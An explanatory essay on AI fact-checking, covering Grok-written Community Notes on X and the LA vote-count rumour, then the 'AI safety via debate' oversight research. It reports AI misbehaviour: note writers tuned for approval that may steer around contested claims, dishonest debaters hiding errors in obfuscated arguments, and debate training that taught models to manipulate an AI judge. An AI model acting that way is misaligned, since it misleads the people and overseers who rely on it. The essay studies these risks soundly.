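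None of these figures measures whether the notes were true. Raters could add tags to explain their ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, they praised the AI's sources more often than the human writers' (58.2 per cent against 51.2) and found its notes less argumentative. When they criticised a note, they tagged it "incorrect" about equally often for the AI (24.0 per cent) and for people (22.6 per cent). They were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary than human ones, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

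### X's own AI writer

X owns the largest AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that this program wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed notes in June 2026. AI's share of displayed notes had grown quickly since January, when Indicator put it at about 18 per cent for all AI writers combined.

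All six authors work for SpaceXAI, which builds Grok and runs Community Notes, so they have an interest in showing that the program works. But they have published its code, and X releases the data on notes and ratings, so outsiders can check the main counts.

The program drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of which has had extra training on past notes and ratings so that it writes notes people will find helpful. Other models then reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After publication, the program deletes notes that are getting poor ratings, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves the volunteers' time. Of the ratings given to the program's notes, 29 per cent went to notes that X eventually displayed, compared with 17 per cent for notes by the best human writers.

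Human raters still decide whether a note appears, but every stage of the program's work, from the choice of post to the deletion, is geared toward winning approval. Training on approval can make a chatbot sycophantic. The risk of flattery is smaller here because approval from both political sides is harder to win than approval from one user. The program can still raise its success rate by avoiding claims on which the two sides will never agree.

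X's quotas encourage the same choice. An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes displayed minus those rejected as unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. Suppose a writer that specialises in election rumours has 30 of 200 notes displayed and 10 rejected. Its hit rate is 10 per cent, so it may publish 50 notes a day. If another writer concentrates on scams and fake animal videos and has 45 of 200 displayed and 5 rejected, its hit rate is 20 per cent and its limit is 500 a day.

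Miller and colleagues report that AI writers and people often cover different posts. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent had only human ones. They interpret the 42 per cent as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that people had not noticed the post, or had become less active since Grok arrived. On accuracy, they cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined the program.

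X has also tried Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026. The notes improved most when somebody challenged the draft's main claim. They were still shown less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

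### The missing votes in Los Angeles

In June 2026 a false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral primary tested both Grok and Community Notes. The claim was that officials had added about 24,000 votes to the count and that none were for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) traces the claim to a screenshot of vote totals from the Associated Press, a news agency. The agency's automatic feed updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took the screenshot between the two updates.

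| Candidate | Votes over the two updates |
|---|---|
| Spencer Pratt | 21,870 |
| Karen Bass | 12,850 |
| Nithya Raman | 9,521 |

The county's official results showed that Pratt had received more of the new votes than either of his main rivals. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles and a Trump administration appointee, checked the records and called the claim false.

By 10 June, people and AI programs had written 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate and eight argued that the claim was true. X displayed none of the notes. The accurate notes had received plenty of ratings, and an independent note-tracking tool classed nearly all of them as lacking consensus.

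This can happen because the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint when one side calls a correction helpful and the other does not, as it did with note A in the worked example. According to the article, political loyalty caused the split. Some people may also have rated the notes before they saw the county's figures, or judged them unnecessary, but that seems unlikely to explain why 51 notes failed. The same rule also kept the eight false notes off the site.

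Grok did somewhat better, though not at first. In the early hours it called the result anomalous and said the data might be incomplete. That was reasonably cautious, but a reader who already suspected fraud could easily have taken "anomalous" as support. Grok rejected the claim once corrections were available online.

A Collaborative Note made a more instructive mistake by stating that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had received no additional votes. This confirmed the screenshot but not the accusation. The screenshot was genuine, because news sites had briefly displayed those numbers, but they came from a delay in a news feed, and the note presented them as a fact about the ballots. X's tool later corrected the note, but neither version reached consensus.

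### How many false posts have a note

Los Angeles may not have been an unusual case. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, looked for posts on X that repeated false claims about the coming US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 13 of the 189 posts NewsGuard found had a note. One post without a note, which had been online for seven months and had more than 270,000 views, claimed that a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, proved fraud. A judge had extended the hours because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote.

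Other counts give very different rates. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections. The table also includes an earlier NewsGuard count and the posts from Wack and Warren's study.

| Posts | Number | With a displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the Israel–Hamas war, most popular posts, 2023 | 250 | 32% |
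| Misleading posts about US elections, 2024 | 283 | 26% |
| Posts that Grok judged false, early 2026 | about 9,250 | 7.0% |
| False claims about US midterm elections, October 2026 | 189 | 6.9% |

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2023 count included only the most popular posts, which more people see and rate. A post with few views may never get enough ratings for a note to appear. Indicator gives a rate of 20.5 per cent for X in a comparison with Instagram, where only 3.0 per cent of posts that the news agency AFP had checked carried a note. So 6.9 per cent is a poor rate for election claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, but it is not the rate for false posts in general.

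Community Notes does work on some political claims. One displayed note responded to a claim that 30 illegal voters in San Diego had registered at a shop's mailboxes, explaining that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that researchers have long cautioned that Community Notes works best on topics with broad consensus.

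### Accuracy and acceptance

X displays a Community Note only after people on opposite sides of politics have rated it helpful, a test that Grok's answers do not have to pass. Party loyalty alone would not lead both sides to approve a note, so their agreement is useful evidence that it is accurate. A lack of agreement may be only weak evidence that a note is wrong.

Suppose a rater who sympathises with a post approves 60 per cent of true corrections to it and 10 per cent of false ones. This rater's approval multiplies the odds that a correction is true by 6, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

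On a bitterly disputed election, the same rater might approve 5 per cent of true corrections and 1 per cent of false ones. Approval would still multiply the odds that a correction is true by 5. But refusal would multiply them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so a reader should believe a refused correction about as much as before. The 51 accurate notes in Los Angeles were in this position, and their failure gave no reason to doubt the county's figures.

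A post on X looks the same to ordinary readers whether nobody has written a note, the evidence is insufficient, or two camps of raters disagree about dozens of accurate notes. Readers may even take the absence of a note as a sign that the post is accurate. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without labels.

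X could tell readers that notes exist, what sources they cite and that raters disagree along political lines, much as an adjudicator who finds a claim inconclusive lists the missing facts. Some readers would then check the county's results themselves. But this would also draw attention to the false notes, and one of the main purposes of the rating system is to keep unreliable notes from view.

Grok can contradict a post even when everyone in the conversation believes it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants were told that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. The researchers found no such division when the fact-check came from Perplexity. An accurate verdict may therefore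 persuade fewer people because of which AI produced it, or who owns that AI.

### The owner of the model and the platform

In the Los Angeles case, Elon Musk replied to accounts that spread the claim about Pratt, which helped them reach more people. In one reply he wrote, "They’re not even trying hard to hide the fraud anymore." NewsGuard found that his account had also promoted four of the false claims about the midterms, none of which had a note. Musk has said that Community Notes checks everybody, including him.

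Elon Musk's companies control both systems. They decide how to train and instruct Grok, and a small change can affect many answers. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. The change was easy to notice because it made the answers absurd. An instruction to give slightly more weight to certain sources would be much harder to detect from outside.

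There is little sign that Grok simply repeats its owner's opinions. It eventually rejected the claim about Pratt that Musk had promoted. Renault and colleagues also found that Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. These results describe past versions, and the company can change the model at any time. Outsiders could detect a change by putting the same disputed claims to Grok every week, including claims by Musk, and publishing the answers.

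The owner of X has power over Community Notes mainly through its rules. X sets the threshold for display, the quotas and the list of posts that AI writers receive, and decides whether a note may confirm a post. These rules are easier to inspect than a language model. Wack and Warren could find, in the public code, the setting that blocks confirming notes, and anyone could download the 60 notes from Los Angeles and count them.

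Grok and Community Notes are also becoming less independent. Versions of Grok now write about half of the displayed notes, and in Li and Bakker's data 2.6 per cent of the human notes cited Grok as a source. A reader who asks Grok whether a note is right may be consulting much the same model twice.

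## Two AIs argue before a judge who may be wrong

Costello and colleagues found that a language model can argue people into a conspiracy theory about as well as out of one. Listeners might be harder to mislead if a second model argued for the opposite answer and pointed out the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such a contest as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

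### The debate game

The simplest version of debate works like this:

1. Two AIs receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. That AI wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can easily check both.

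A short debate can also test a claim that would take far too long to check in full. For example, Alice might claim there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, when there are really 82,025. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice has to state how many lie in each half of the range. These two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge only has to check that number.

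Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a moderate amount of calculation can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. A judge who only checks one proposed solution is limited to the class NP, which is probably much smaller.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, Bob could refute Alice because he knew how many primes each half contained. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for real questions and human judges.

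"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name one false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. Without that requirement, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent.

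The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Debate needs some evidence like this that the judge can trust. For example, if two AIs argue about whether a coin landed heads, the judge will learn nothing unless someone shows the coin.

### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem they found when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error in it, without either side knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

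They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has such factors picks some number *X* and claims separately that there is no prime factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which without solving a problem that nobody has solved.

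This example would probably not fool a careful judge, who could learn that showing a number has factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the wrong one only 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the argument will look the same as one with no errors. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument.

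*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He gives each smaller claim a probability, and Alice then has to pick one she thinks he got wrong and say whether his number is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

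In the RSA-2048 example, Bob knows that the two claims cannot both be true, so he can give each a 50 per cent probability. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she cannot reliably point to a mistake in his numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

A drawback of the new rules is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90 per cent chance, but if each has a 99 per cent chance, the whole has only a 37 per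 cent chance. Few people could tell 99 per cent confidence from 99.9 per cent, so the new rules reject such an argument even when every step is true. To win, the prover has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and they are now co-authors. The corrected theorem concerns ideal players. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a small test that did not get truthful reasoning out of trained models, although these had only about a billion parameters.

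### Believers and sceptics judge COVID-19 claims

Another possible weakness is that Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind if Alice begins with a falsehood the judge already believes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 who shared the mainstream scientific view of the disease and 34 who doubted it.

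The judges assessed 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge first marked a claim as true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources. The judge could question either copy before answering again.

For comparison, the same people judged claims through consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 judgements each for debate and consultancy. The comparison comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which judges also gave probabilities so that they could report low confidence when a debate had not helped them.

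| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points are debate's leads over consultancy, not the amounts that judges improved. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them worse but made sceptical judges somewhat better. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

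Consultancy did harm because a wrong adviser still misled many judges, though it was less persuasive than a right one. 75 per cent of judges ended up with the right answer when the AI argued correctly against their first answer, while 51 per cent of judges who started out correct gave up the right answer when the AI argued against it. Mainstream judges were persuaded by a wrong adviser more often than sceptical ones, perhaps because they were more willing to trust an AI that cited scientific papers.

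Debate also gave human judges a better sense of how sure to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Reporting 50 per cent confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

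### AI judges that play a person

The same study also replaced the people with AI judges. GPT-4o judged debates while playing a persona with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges. These AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters also knew about the persona, and 77.3 per cent when they did not. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human judges, who were right 70.1 per cent of the time.

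The role-playing judges imitated people poorly. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the human judge in about 66 per cent of cases. Two judges with these accuracies would agree in about 61 per cent of cases even if their errors were independent, so it is unclear why playing a person helped. GPT-4o was also the debater, and a model may more easily follow arguments written by a copy of itself.

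### Ten technologies and 507 people

Most people already have opinions about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. They analysed the judgements of 507 people and balanced the groups so that about half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

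Each person chose between two more specific statements, one of which the researchers had marked as true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The participants were not allowed to look anything up.

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 people to 53, among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after the debate. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

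The 19 changes against four support the idea that true arguments have an advantage. The final score of 57.6 per cent is weaker evidence. With 92 people, its margin of error is about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The group began below 50 per cent, partly because the researchers had written the false statements to sound plausible. Of those who started with the false general belief, only 44 per cent chose the right statement after the debate.

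Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, might have to decide whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group got 58.4 per cent right, which could also be due to chance.

After 216 people had read the same debates and answered alone, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted.

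| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting did best, but its lead over a simple majority comes from only two groups. Some participants also discussed the debate with each other in an online chat lasting three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after discussing it.

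Confident answers were also more likely to be right. In a larger pool of judges, 61.3 per cent of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 75.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28 per cent of answers were that confident, so a procedure that accepted only those would leave nearly three-quarters of the cases undecided.

### AI judges on the same questions

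The AI judges had much more knowledge than the people did. Before reading anything, most answered more than 84 per cent of the questions correctly.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
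| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. By the usual standard of .05, only GPT-5.2's gain and the small Gemma model's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses that threshold.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information the judge lacks. A judge model that has already learned the right answer has little to gain, and a clever argument for the wrong answer may persuade it to change its answer. A weak model may be unable to follow the arguments. Earlier experiments, as they summarise them, fit the first point. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In one of the experiments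 with hidden texts, human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

By these figures, someone who asked GPT-5.2 which statement was true would have been right far more often than the people who read a debate between two copies of a strong model. But that person would have had to take the answer on trust, which debate is meant to avoid.

The 2018 argument is about debaters that have practised until they can hardly improve, but neither study trained its models to win debates. Practice could help honest debaters expose lies, but it could also help dishonest ones exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training on debates improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to manipulate the AI judge.

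### When the correct minority gives way

Panels of AI judges produced the most worrying result. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and others to hold the false one. The judges read a debate, discussed it for three rounds and gave a final answer. Panels of three were split two to one between the beliefs, and panels of seven were split four to three.

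On some panels every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, while others drew on five different models. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
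| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges in the minority generally drift towards the majority, whether it is right or wrong. In uniform panels of three, 25.1 per cent of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2 per cent of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a unanimous decision, the minority figure rose to 53.8 per cent. Pressure from the majority explains why minority judges give way, but not why correct ones gave way more often than wrong ones. In uniform panels of three, the correct minority judges were even slightly more confident than the wrong ones.

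Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. False positions may be more persuasive in such discussions, which would contradict the central claim of the 2018 proposal. Or the judges may have held on more firmly to the false belief because of how they responded to their instructions, which told each judge to answer authentically from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model playing a stubborn sceptic may refuse to change its mind because that fits the role, in which case the result shows little about the strength of false arguments.

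The evidence is also uneven. When the researchers controlled for each side's confidence, the difference between correct and wrong minorities could have been due to chance. The difference between uniform and mixed panels is clear with seven judges but not with three. The judges in mixed panels also played people of different ages and backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

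A jury made up of copies of one model can become less accurate when its members have to agree. Panels of three copies that had to agree fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent accuracy during the discussion, while panels that voted without discussion scored 53.8 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share their errors, and making them talk until they agree also removes the dissent that might have revealed a mistake.

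### Who decided which answers were right

The COVID-19 claims came from an existing collection in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove claims that could not be verified or whose answers were likely to change, and checked the rest by hand. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes many of the claims that people find hardest to settle.

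Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA, and no outside expert verified them. Some of the "true" statements are only roughly true. One is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, "which significantly constrained the existing market". The alternative is that the country paid for exploratory research, then changed its priorities after concluding such flights were not viable.

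In one of the debates, the side defending the "true" statement dates the ban to 1973 and the start of Concorde's commercial service to 1976, which would mean there was no passenger market when the ban began. The ban also covered only flights over American territory. The "false" statement is partly right, because the United States did spend public money on a supersonic airliner before Congress stopped the funding in 1971. The "true" statement is probably still the better of the two, since Concorde did fly and the ban did limit its routes. But a judge who chose the "false" statement because of the dates would have been marked wrong.

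Another question is whether 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". The correct answer, according to the key, is yes. Someone thinking of printed tissue or an ear might agree, but someone thinking of a working kidney ready for transplant might not. The researchers would have put the second person in the group with a false belief, although the two may disagree only about what counts as fabricating an organ.

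### Two readers who start on opposite sides

The wine-drinking friends could let two AIs debate their question and then answer it again separately. The results for the 92 people give a rough idea of what would happen. Of those who began with the right answer, 34 out of 38 kept it. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 19 out of 54 corrected it. If one friend starts out right and the other wrong, and the debate affects them independently, the possible outcomes are:

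| After the debate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both have the right answer | 31% |
| Both have the wrong answer | 7% |
| They still disagree | 62% |

When the two readers in a pair do agree, they are right more than four times as often as they are wrong, which helps. But most pairs would still disagree. A third person who knew only that one such reader had chosen an answer would have little reason to accept it, because at 57.6 per cent accuracy the reader's choice multiplies the odds that the answer is right by just 1.36.

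The friends could do better than these judges by checking what the debaters claimed. Looking up when Concorde entered service takes less time than reading six statements about it. Debate may be more useful for finding out which facts to check than for reaching a verdict from the arguments alone.

### Questions whose best answer is "approximately"

Suppose one AI defends "Newton's law of gravity is true" and the other defends "Newton's law of gravity is false". The second only has to point out that the law's prediction for the drift of Mercury's orbit is off by 43 arcseconds per century. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, so that a short exchange can stand for a much longer argument. That rule suits a proof, which one wrong step can ruin, but it makes the less useful answer win when the subject is an approximate law.

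The original proposal does not require such a crude question. The debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. They can also say they don't know, if they can persuade the judge that this is justified. If asked how accurate Newton's law is, one AI could state the size of the error and the conditions in which it stays small, and the other could dispute either claim. After Barnes and Christiano found that people could not agree on what makes a claim "true", they made their debates about which of two answers is better.

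Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. An honest debater reports 98 per cent, and a dishonest one reports 99.99. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Their scoring instead uses the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses 10.6.

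Conclusions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence are harder to debate. The case against the benefits of wine rests on dozens of studies of different quality, while a debate follows one line of argument to its end. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces add up, as when the number of primes in a range is the sum of the numbers in its two halves, but are unsure about other cases. For instance, if ten studies share a fault, their combined weight depends on how the fault affects them all, and a debate about any one of them may not reveal this.

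Neither of the two experiments with people tested approximate answers. Both gave the debaters two fixed positions and the judges no third choice. Carro and colleagues also required the debaters to keep to opposing lines of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards a shared position. For a question about Newton's law, the best result would be a shared position with an agreed margin of error.
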